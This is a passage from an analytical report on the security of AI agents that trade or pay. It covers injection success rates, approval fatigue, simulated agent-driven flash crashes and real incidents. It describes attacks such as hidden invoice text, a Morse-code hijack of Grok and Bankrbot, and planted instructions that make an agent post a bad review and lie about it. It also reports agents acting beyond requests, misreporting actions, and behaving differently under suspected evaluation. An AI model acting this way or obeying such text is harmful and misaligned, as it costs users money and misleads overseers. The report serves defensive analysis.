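The test used fixed texts and only one run per case, and developers have since released stronger models. Zhao and colleagues also tried a defense that combined a filter for suspicious text with rules that checked each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack reached its goal, and the defense interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. Some of the rules protected the same wallet, email and firewall settings that the attacks targeted, and the researchers caution against treating the defense as general protection.

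### Attackers who adapt

Defenses that score well against fixed attacks can still fail against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, so the large developers know about the problem.

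Anthropic's own figures suggest that a perfect score can be short-lived. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test published in February. In the July coding test, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded at least once against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. The scenarios may have differed, but stronger attacks are a more likely explanation than a much weaker model. Gray Swan's attacker had practiced on these scenarios with older models, so an attacker that practiced on Opus 5 itself might do better against it.

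Defenders reply that such tests are harsher than real life. Anthropic points out that its test attackers can practice on the exact scenario and try many times, whereas a real attacker doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent and risks being noticed with each attempt. This argument works well for an agent that a company built for itself and never showed to outsiders.

This argument is weaker for consumer products, because a criminal can practice on his own account and can guess many victims' instructions from the ones companies suggest. The AI company might detect his practice runs, but the victim would see only the finished attack. A realistic test should therefore allow the attacker more than a single attempt with a stock phrase, but less than unlimited practice on the victim's own task.

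The models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the Claude models released in November suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its scores could overstate how well it resists injection in real use, although the article gives no evidence that this has happened.

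### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, it is about 33%. An attempt means the agent reads a text containing an attack, so reading 200 ordinary news articles does not count as 200 attempts.

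Real injection attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The real rates are lower because some combinations of attack and task succeed much more easily than others. An agent that has resisted a text 50 times in the same task will probably resist it again.

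Successful attacks were also clustered in the coding test. If the 0.56% rate had applied equally to all 40 scenarios, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them, but he did so in only 13. A user's risk is therefore higher than average if their tasks resemble those 13 scenarios and lower if they resemble the others.

Clustering is less comforting for a company with many customers, because a text that hijacks one copy of a model will often hijack other copies doing the same task. Thousands of customers could lose money on the same day. *AgentCanary* (2026) identifies this as the main danger of indirect injection, since an attacker can alter a shared web page once and affect every agent that reads it afterward. Suppose 200,000 customers' agents each read one attack in a year, and 0.2% of the attacks succeed. An average of 400 agents would be hijacked a year, but the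 company might see almost none in most years and several thousand in a bad one.

The chance can also be higher than the formula gives. Attackers who learn from each failure are more likely to succeed on later attempts, as Jin and colleagues found with phone agents. An early success may also leave a false record in the agent's memory that helps the next attack. In both cases, a success rate measured on first attempts would understate the risk.

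### What would justify unsupervised payments

An agent can be tricked into sending money to the wrong person even if it is not unusually vulnerable to injection. In December 2026, CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* described a test by Cloudsine, a cybersecurity firm, in a simulated bank. The agent had to read an invoice, check whether the payment looked legitimate and then pay it. Cloudsine hid instructions in the invoice in white text, which a person would not see. The agent followed them and redirected the money, although Cloudsine researcher Heng Chuansong said the system was not considered especially vulnerable to injection. CNA gives no success rate and does not name the model, so the test shows that such a theft is possible but not how likely it is.

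The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on how much each successful attack costs. A customer's expected yearly loss is roughly the number of attacks her agent reads, times the success rate, times the cost of each success. Suppose the agent reads ten attacks a year, and 0.2% succeed. If a hijacked payment costs $50, she loses $1 a year on average, which many people would accept for the convenience. If it costs $10,000, the average loss is $200 a year, but most customers would lose nothing and a few would lose $10,000 or more.

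To bring that second figure down to $1, the success rate would have to be 0.001%, or one in 100,000. That is a reasonable standard for letting an agent send up to $10,000 to new recipients with nobody watching, and it is 200 times lower than Opus 5's rate for a single fixed attack. The number of attacks per year is an assumption, since nobody has good figures for it yet. If agents faced a hundred attacks a year, the success rate would have to be ten times lower still.

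Testers should also measure the rate against an attacker who knows the kind of task the customer is likely to set. The attacker should have practiced on the current product, with its usual safeguards on, for at least the 200 attempts per scenario that Anthropic allows. Testers would then measure the rate on fresh runs, as in the proposed test of Gemini, counting each payment to a recipient the user had not chosen. They should include invoices that have a false account number but no instructions, since the customer loses the same money either way.

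Developers would have trouble proving that even a perfect product met this standard, because testers would need to try about 300,000 varied attacks without a single success to be 95% confident that the success rate was below one in 100,000. Training has made successful injection much rarer in the best models, and that may already be enough for small payments. For large payments, developers could more easily show that software blocks transfers to unknown recipients than that a model almost never attempts them.

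According to CNA, three Singaporean government agencies advised people in November to avoid giving personal agents access to bank accounts. This advice is stricter than necessary for an account holding $50, but sensible for one holding a family's savings.

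## Whether approvals and account limits contain the damage

A hijacked or mistaken agent does little harm if its user refuses the bad order, or if the account's limits keep the order small. Unlike limits, approvals depend on the user's attention. The evidence on both comes mostly from programming tools, simulations and academic trading agents, because brokers have published very little about their own.

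### How often people catch a bad action

The largest experiment on approvals took place in programming. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. An automated check that uses a model to review each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

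Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. A customer has more reason to read a request to spend her own money, and an order for 40 shares of Microsoft is easier to understand than a line of code. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas an order for a stock she has never heard of may look just like one of the agent's good suggestions.

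Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, but that figure proves little by itself because most of the requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A broker might therefore get more careful answers by asking a customer to approve a day's trading plan rather than each order, as long as the broker's software then held the agent to the plan.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who did not work in software. In one group, 34 participants had to allow or deny each of 18 actions during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these 40% of the time. Twelve people let the agent read recent bank transactions, and eleven let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. The rate falls to 32% without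 a phone call to confirm a flight, which 30 people approved and many travelers might welcome. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, with no real money at stake.

The best evidence for approvals comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of 22 people and 16 manipulative website designs, such as a box ticked in advance or an extra item added to the basket. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, on the other eight. People avoided ten of the designs more often when supervising than when working alone, and two less often. Everybody avoided the other four in both conditions. Participants almost always checked the agent's work when it explicitly asked them to confirm an action, such as placing an order.

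This is encouraging for Gemini's handover at the payment step, but the study also shows what people can miss in a final check. Participants looked mainly at the item the agent had chosen and often ignored the alternatives, and only a third of supervised attempts avoided the design that hid important information. Participants could also reject an action by just skipping the rest of the recording, while a real customer who rejected it would have to do the task herself or go without.

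### Habituation

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. A trading agent that requests approval for three orders a day would reach 50 requests in about three and a half weeks. Requests spread over weeks may tire people less than 50 in one session, but no study has measured this for trading.

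Some users switch approval requests off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a survey of 16 people who use agents, in which 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss the prompts, and only three read them carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users start a quarter of their interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving. A broker therefore shouldn't take a long run of approvals as a sign that a customer trusts her agent.

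In Yan's experiment, asking users for approval less often did not make them better at rejecting actions that went too far. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% among people who saw every request. A session of 18 actions may have been too short for fatigue to matter much.

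A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. Its members could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, the share of overreaching actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action without rules. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a customer's confidence in her settings is poor evidence that they protect her.

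### Who describes the action

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if a hijacked agent writes the description of it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) demonstrates this with a hijacked agent's email to the user's boss, with a hidden copy to an attacker. The agent's description mentions the email but not the copy. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the email when they saw this description and refused it when separate software displayed the actual recipients. Because the approvers were models, the test doesn't show how often people would notice the extra address if it were displayed, but they couldn't notice it if the screen left it out.

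People seldom suspect an agent they have chosen to work with. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants use compromised agents in nine realistic scenarios. In one, a note hidden in a résumé biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75% had said they were confident of recognizing AI risks. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user and take little effort to check.

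An agent can also misreport what it has done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an attack from a public competition in which planted text contained instructions for a shopping agent to post a bad review and tell the user that it had posted the good one she wanted. A customer who relies on an agent's report of its trades could similarly miss a bad order.

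Many approval requests give the user too little information, even when nobody has attacked the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in current products show a single line of code, and that some describe what the user is approving only as "this action". A broker's own app can show much more, including the stock, the amount, the likely price and how thinly the stock trades, all taken from the order that the broker's servers will execute. The broker should then execute exactly that order, because the customer's approval is worthless if an attacker can change the order afterward.

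Such a screen would expose an agent that claimed to be buying an index fund while ordering shares in a tiny company. It would help less if the agent named the tiny company and gave a persuasive but false reason for buying it.

### When the customer believes the story too

Requiring a customer's approval for trades protects her from false news only if she can tell it is false when her agent can't, and the same report may fool them both. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped $2.2 billion off its market value in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed a version of that release to three current models, and all three sold in every trial. Investors who sold Emulex because of the fake release would presumably also have approved an agent's order to sell.

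The delay that makes approvals inconvenient may help when an agent acts on a false report. If the agent proposes a sale at 2 a.m. and the customer sees the request at breakfast, the company may already have denied the report. A broker could get some of this benefit by holding large orders for half an hour when a single recent report prompted them. The delay would hurt customers whenever the news was true, and orders based on a hoax would still go through if nobody corrected it in time.

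### What a $200 cap can and cannot do

Suppose a customer puts $2,000 in a dedicated account. Her broker caps each of the agent's orders at $200 and allows three orders a day. A hijacked agent can then spend at most $600 a day, however persuasive the attacker's text. What she loses depends on what the agent buys:

loss = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃

Each *a* is the amount of an order, at most $200, and each *f* is the fraction of that amount she loses before she can sell. The falls in this table are illustrative assumptions.

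| What the agent buys with $600 | Assumed fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A large index fund | 1% | $6 |
| Shares in one large company | 10% | $60 |
| A thinly traded stock that the attacker is selling | 80% | $480 |
| Options that expire worthless | 100% | $600 |

Losses under the same cap can therefore differ by a factor of 100. For this customer, a rule that kept the agent out of thinly traded stocks and options would reduce the possible loss more than lowering the cap from $200 to $100. If the broker let the agent sell options or trade with borrowed money, a loss could exceed the price of the order, so the broker would have to cap the possible loss instead of the price.

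The daily limit mainly gives her time to notice a problem. If nobody does, the agent can spend the whole $2,000 by the fourth day. The limit also makes a notification after each trade much more useful, because a customer who reads it the same evening can still save at least $1,400.

A cap on trading does not limit what a hijacked agent can disclose. If the customer also has $300,000 in a retirement account that the agent can read, a swindler could use the agent to learn her balances and holdings, then cite them to impersonate her broker convincingly. Cutting the dedicated account from $2,000 to $20 would not change this risk. The broker would have to restrict what the agent can read beforehand, because the customer cannot take the information back once it has leaked.

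### What academic trading agents leave out

Wang and Saxena wanted to know whether the designs that builders copy include such limits. They selected 15 academic trading agents from 127 candidate papers and rated them with their FARSIGHT framework. Four of its measures concern market stress: whether an agent notices a coming crash, reacts quickly, contains its losses and recovers. Five concern security, including protection against false news, planted instructions and altered memory.

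No design earned full credit on any measure of market stress, and 39 of the 60 ratings on these measures gave no credit. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. None describes an agent that both records where its news came from and looks for a second source. Full credit for security was rare and went only to designs that lacked the feature an attacker would exploit, such as long-term memory. A low rating means only that the paper does not describe a control. The individual ratings also involve some judgment, since a separate assessment by a language model disagreed with 53% of them.

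Seven of the 15 designs have released code, which the researchers audited with a language model and an automated search. None of the seven has code outside the model that enforces a position limit or a stop-loss, a rule that sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code contains neither. Two releases run model-written code directly on the user's computer, so a planted headline could lead to harmful code running there as well as a bad trade.

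The gap matters because people use this code. TradingAgents, the most popular of the designs, has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. But none of the seven releases can place an order until somebody connects it to a broker, and that person could add limits then or choose a broker that enforces them. American rules require brokers with direct market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, though a $200 purchase of a worthless stock would rarely reach such a limit.

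### One headline and 400 agents

A limit that protects one customer may not protect a market in which many agents react to the same news. To study this, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a holding of 300 shares, recent prices and, in half the cases, an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

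The models differed more on real hoaxes. When they read the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna usually held and said the report needed confirmation. Gemini's reaction depended on whether it recognized the old hoax, which will not help an agent with a new one. When the tweet named President Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and often mentioned the 2013 hack. When the tweet said "the President" instead, it sold 96% of the time.

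The researchers then simulated a market for a single stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares, followed one model's measured behavior and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought 80 shares per second for each dollar the price fell below $100. The researchers counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. The market crashed in every run with 300 or more agents, whichever model they followed. At 400 agents, the price fell by nearly 10% on average before recovering, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

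The headline reached about 373 of the 400 agents, which together sold about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 per second. Other traders would buy roughly 80 more shares per second for each dollar the price fell, so they could absorb those sales only after a fall of almost $6. The rest of the fall probably came from large orders arriving in bunches while the market was already thinning. A conventional seller who sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%.

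American exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. In 300 simulated runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents, this pause never started. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

The researchers also tested controls outside the model. An automatic halt blocked new orders from agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Hard limits capped each agent's holding and stopped it from trading after a 3% loss. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents after the fake headline, after a large ordinary sale, and in a crash that started without the agents.

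| Controls | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With both the halt and the hard limits in place, no run crashed, and the agents no longer made the other two shocks worse. Requiring a second source stopped the fake headline but didn't stop agents from selling because the price was falling. The halt also interrupted trading in calm conditions, stopping 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

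In the simulations, replacing a loss limit that stopped an agent from trading with a stop-loss that sold its shares turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half. Each wave of sales pushed the price low enough to trigger the next. A threshold that stops the agent, like Coinbase's, is therefore a better model for a market full of agents than an automatic sale, although a single investor might reasonably prefer to sell.

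### Testing the simulation's assumptions

The agents in the main experiment were more alike than real customers' agents would be. Wang and Saxena varied them in several ways:

| Change | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek agents, no change | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
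| Decisions every 1 to 10 minutes, on separate schedules | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the three models hardly helped, because they all sold on this headline. Checking the news on separate schedules helped most. Real agents check at different times, so the figures for a shared four-minute schedule overstate the danger. Even on separate schedules, though, 600 agents caused a crash in 97% of runs.

Selling a whole holding in one order also made the market easier to crash. When agents split their sales into four orders, 200 agents never crashed the market, but 400 still crashed it every time. Most runs used recorded decisions, which could miss how a model reacts to prices that agents have already pushed down. A check using live decisions from Luna gave the same results, with crashes in 9 of 10 runs for 200 agents and all five for 400.

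The size of each agent's holding is harder to defend. Each agent held 300 shares at $100, or $30,000, about 18 times the average in Robinhood's agent accounts this autumn. Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times deeper than their main one, would be only about 1% of those accounts. But these agents would hold $45 million, or 18% of the roughly $250 million in all of Robinhood's agent accounts in late October. To cause the crash, they would need to have all $45 million in the same stock and sell within minutes of one another.

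Caps like those in the $2,000 example would shrink such a sale further. At $200 an order, 400 agents could sell $80,000 of stock in one wave instead of $12 million, and it would take 60,000 agents to reach $12 million. The same caps would slow an agent trying to sell a stock that really was collapsing, so the customer would need to be able to sell it herself.

### Agents' money and the size of the market

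Robinhood's agents still handle too little money to threaten the market as a whole. PolicyLayer reports that chief executive Vlad Tenev said in June that customers' agents were trading "millions of dollars per day". By mid-November, Robinhood had counted $1.6 billion in notional volume, or roughly $13 million per trading day since the launch, spread over many stocks, options and cryptocurrencies. The false 2013 tweet briefly erased more than 500 times as much value as all of Robinhood's agent accounts held in October.

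Agents could already move the share prices of very small companies, though. Suppose investors normally trade $100,000 of a company's shares a day. If 500 agents each placed a $200 buy order after reading the same false report, their orders would equal a full day's trading within minutes. Five hundred is one in 300 of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September. An attacker who already owned the shares could sell to these agents at the higher price, and every order would be within its cap.

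Customers cannot prevent this with their own settings, because each of them sees only one small order. The broker sees all of its customers' orders and could pause agents' purchases of a stock when many agents suddenly try to buy it. It could also limit agents to stocks with a minimum daily trading volume. Robinhood suggests using agents to search for little-known companies, which such a rule would restrict.

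The danger to larger markets will increase if accounts grow and many agents rely on the same few models. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England has warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and that Democrats on a House committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about correlated trading by AI agents. The simulation justifies preparing halts now, but it doesn't show that today's agents could crash a large company's shares.

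### What brokers could publish

Brokers already hold most of the records needed to measure how well their controls work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how quickly people respond to approval requests and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that contain a serious error, with the software blocking the action whatever the reviewer decides. A broker could run this test with customers who agreed to take part. If customers still rejected nine in ten planted errors after 100 requests, brokers would be justified in much of the trust they place in approvals. Brokers would need to rely on limits instead if customers did as badly as Anthropic's testers.

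Robinhood is introducing Trade Approvals for outside agents in stages, so it could compare losses in accounts that have the feature with losses in similar accounts still waiting for it. Comparing customers who keep approvals on with those who turn them off would be less reliable, because those who turn them off may also take more risks.

To judge caps, it would help to know how many blocked orders customers then placed themselves. That share would show whether a cap mainly stops unwanted trades or interrupts trades customers want. Brokers should also report losses from disputed orders by type of investment and amount, including the largest losses, because an average would hide the few customers whose agents bought nearly worthless stocks. They should report separately how often agents read accounts in which the agents cannot trade.

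Measuring correlated trading would require brokers to publish how many agents traded the same stock in the same direction within five minutes, and those agents' share of all trading in that stock. A regulator could combine the figures from several brokers, since customers of different brokers may use the same model and read the same news. If such agents rarely made up more than 1% of trading, even in small companies' shares, caps on individual accounts would probably be enough for now. If they often made up a large share, brokers would need halts that cover all their customers' agents at once.

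## What has gone wrong in real use

Experiments show how agents can fail, but not how often they fail real customers. Few real cases are documented well enough to answer that question. The largest documented losses involve agents that hold cryptocurrency. Meta's assistant Muse has caused a series of smaller mishaps. No public report appears to confirm that an attacker has hijacked a phone maker's assistant, or an agent at a regulated broker, outside a test.

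The table sorts the cases into hijacks, errors, and actions that went beyond what the user asked for. It also marks ordinary break-ins, in which somebody steals a login or a key, because news reports often describe these as if the attacker had tricked the model.

| Case | What the agent could use | Result | Type | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 18, 2025 | A cryptocurrency wallet | About $106,000 stolen | Break-in | Operator's account |
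| Lobstar Wilde, February 22, 2026 | A cryptocurrency wallet | Tokens worth about $250,000 on paper given away | Error | Transfer certain; cause rests on the developer's account |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 4, 2026 | A wallet linked to Grok | $150,000 to $200,000 in tokens taken, reportedly returned | Hijack | Fairly well |
| Bankr, May 19, 2026 | Users' wallets | 14 wallets breached; estimates run from $150,000 to over $440,000 | Hijack or break-in | Cause unknown |
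| Muse hotel booking, September 2026 | A payment card | Two bookings for one stay; the hotel canceled one | Error | A journalist's own experience |
| Muse keyboard sale, September 2026 | A Facebook Marketplace listing | Seller's address given to a buyer | Beyond the request | Seller's screenshots |
| Muse purchases, autumn 2026 | Not described | Overpriced pet insurance; a nonrefundable stay | Error; beyond the request | Meta employees' internal posts |
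| OpenClaw inbox, 2026 | An email account | Entire inbox deleted | Error | Press reports |
| Agents at American banks, reported October 22, 2026 | Customers' logins | Unrequested actions; no confirmed loss | Beyond the request | Unnamed sources |

### A tip that emptied the wallet

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde. In his post introducing the bot, quoted by HODL FM (2026), he said he had given it a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, a cryptocurrency, and told it to "make no mistakes". He wanted it to turn the money into $1 million. According to COIN360 (2026), the bot also held about 5% of all tokens of LOBSTAR, a joke cryptocurrency named after it. Supporters had sent it these tokens. The bot sometimes tipped people on X small amounts of tokens.

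On February 22 a stranger asked the bot for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The bot sent him all the LOBSTAR tokens it had, 52.4 million. It valued them at about $250,000, according to a Finder article that Boston 25 News republished. MEXC's *5 Things We Know About the AI Bot* (2026) puts their value at $441,000. The recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens he sold because few people wanted to buy them, so the bot could not have raised $250,000 from them either.

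DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports Pash's explanation that a technical problem reset the agent's session and erased its record of what it owned, and that the agent then misread its token balance and sent all of it as the tip.

MEXC's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026) relays a different theory, that the bot misunderstood data from an API and sent 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439. The smaller number would have been worth about $250, close to what the stranger asked for. But if the bot had just typed three extra zeros, it would be a coincidence that the total matched its entire holding. Both explanations could be true if the bot read its balance as a thousandth of its real size, because sending everything would then have looked like a tip of about the right size.

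The transfer certainly happened, but Pash is the only source for its cause. Some users suspected a publicity stunt, and the token's price rose by nearly 190% afterward. If Pash's account is right, the agent made a mistake and was not hijacked. The stranger openly asked for 4 SOL, and the agent regularly gave tips, so training it to resist planted instructions would not have prevented the mistake. A $500 limit on each transfer, enforced by the wallet's software, would still have applied after the agent lost its memory.

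### Tricked models and stolen access

The clearest hijack in real use involved two AI systems, Bankrbot and Grok. Bankr is a service that lets people trade and transfer cryptocurrency by writing to its agent, Bankrbot, in public posts on X. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* explains that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with the bot. One such wallet was linked to Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X.

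On May 4, an attacker used a Morse code message to get Grok and Bankrbot to transfer 3 billion tokens out of the Grok-linked wallet, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. Grok probably decoded the message in a public reply, and Bankrbot then treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness in a laboratory test of connected agents. The OECD entry is AI-generated, so its details call for some caution. The attacker later returned the money and deleted his account, according to a headline listed in ThreatCluster's *Bankr* (2026), a page that collects security news.

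Two weeks later Bankr had a larger problem, and its cause is much less certain. On May 19 it announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It stopped all transactions and promised to repay the losses. Yellow put these at roughly $150,000, but ThreatCluster's *Kucoin Bankr Wallets Compromised in Social Engineering Attack, $440,000 Stolen* (2026) puts them at $440,000 and attributes the attack to misplaced trust between Grok and Bankrbot, as in the earlier case. The founder of SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, also thought prompt injection was involved, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026).

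Bankr's announcement did not say that the attacker had tricked its agent. It told victims to abandon the affected wallets and set up new ones, and Yellow explains that the attacker might have their seed phrases. A wallet's keys are made from its seed phrase, so anyone who has the phrase can move the money without involving an AI model. If Bankr had been sure that the attacker had only tricked its agent, switching the agent off would have been enough. The advice may have been just a precaution, but it is a reason not to count this case as a confirmed injection. Bankr could settle the matter by disclosing whether its agent requested the transfers from the 14 wallets and which posts the agent had read beforehand.

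The theft from AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, looks more like an ordinary break-in. The bot's maintainer called it a "dashboard access hack", and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* says the attacker reportedly got into the bot's control panel at 2 a.m. and queued two instructions to transfer the money. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* instead suggested that the attacker had manipulated the bot through social media posts. It reported that two "malicious replies" had prompted the bot to send about 55 ether, a cryptocurrency.

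If so, the model followed an attacker's instructions, but they arrived through a channel it was supposed to obey, so even a model that ignored every stranger on X would have sent the money. A better-protected login might have kept the attacker out, and a rule that the wallet could pay only known addresses would have stopped the transfer even after he got in. Such a rule would also have blocked the transfer from Grok's wallet, but it would not have protected the 14 Bankr users if the attacker had their keys.

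### Mistakes by a consumer assistant

Muse is closer to what ordinary phone users have. More than 10 million people had downloaded it by November, and it works with their cards and online accounts. A journalist described one of its first reported money errors in The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. He asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary in French, Muse wrongly told him that the payment had failed and that his card had not been charged. When he showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a confirmation number, but it had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff canceled one, which saved him $408 plus taxes and fees.

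Long before AI agents, customers of online shops could be charged twice if they retried a payment whose outcome was unclear. Shops usually prevent this by giving each purchase a unique number, so that the payment system can detect a second attempt and refuse it. This works for both people and agents, but only if the second attempt uses the same number. If an agent starts a new booking instead, the booking gets a new number and the payment system won't detect the duplicate.

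In November, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse, the company's AI agent. One employee said Muse had accidentally enrolled his dog in an insurance plan costing $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026). Another employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carried the Reuters report, says he had never shared a bank account with Muse and feared the balances were somebody else's.

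Reuters could not determine whether the balances were real. Meta says that the model made up many such messages and that the company has fixed the problem. A member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that the made-up messages seemed to come from instructions pushing Muse to write to users between sessions, and that they tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as finances and security. This account is plausible, but an agent with access to money could still do real harm if it acted on a balance it had made up.

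Meta calls the cases "isolated incidents" and says its employees use different versions of Muse than the public does. The posts came mostly from a group for reporting faults, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common they are.

Agents can also destroy data. OpenClaw, the agent that Zhao and colleagues tested with a live wallet, deleted the entire inbox of a Meta researcher who works on AI safety. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), she had told it to manage an email inbox too large for it. Her expertise did not prevent the loss, which is a poor sign for less experienced users who give OpenClaw access to a wallet.

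### Doing more than the user asked

In late September, Matt Robb let Meta's Muse AI handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a $15 keyboard. Screenshots he posted show Muse accepting a lower price, giving a buyer Robb's address and arranging a pickup that evening. The buyer arrived at about 9:15. At 9:27 Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was not available and did not know that anyone was coming. The buyer left angry at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating, according to Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address*.

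Robb lost a sale worth less than $15, but a stranger had his home address, which a spending cap would not have prevented. Meta says that Muse asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending messages. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* suggests that Muse treated the pickup as part of the task it already had permission for. Meta was investigating, and Sood (2026) notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Without Meta's log, nobody outside the company can tell whether Muse ignored a limit or Robb had granted more access than he realized.

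The same doubt applies to an employee's complaint that Muse had booked a nonrefundable Airbnb stay without permission, and to Muse's reading of private messages. One employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal. Reuters then reproduced the behavior with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that Muse read the messages through Android's notification permission and, on a Mac, through accessibility and screenshot tools, while an iPhone blocked the attempt.

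These tests are stronger evidence than the employees' posts because Reuters reproduced the result. They also support Signal's warning about agents that read private messages. Signal's block on screenshots would not have stopped the Android version, which took the text from notifications. Meta says Muse uses only permissions that users explicitly grant, but one employee found that access to notifications was on by default, and the woman with the Signal message did not recall being asked about other apps. Apple has since tested separate permissions for agents on the Mac, though permissions users granted earlier stay in effect.

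### Agents inside bank accounts

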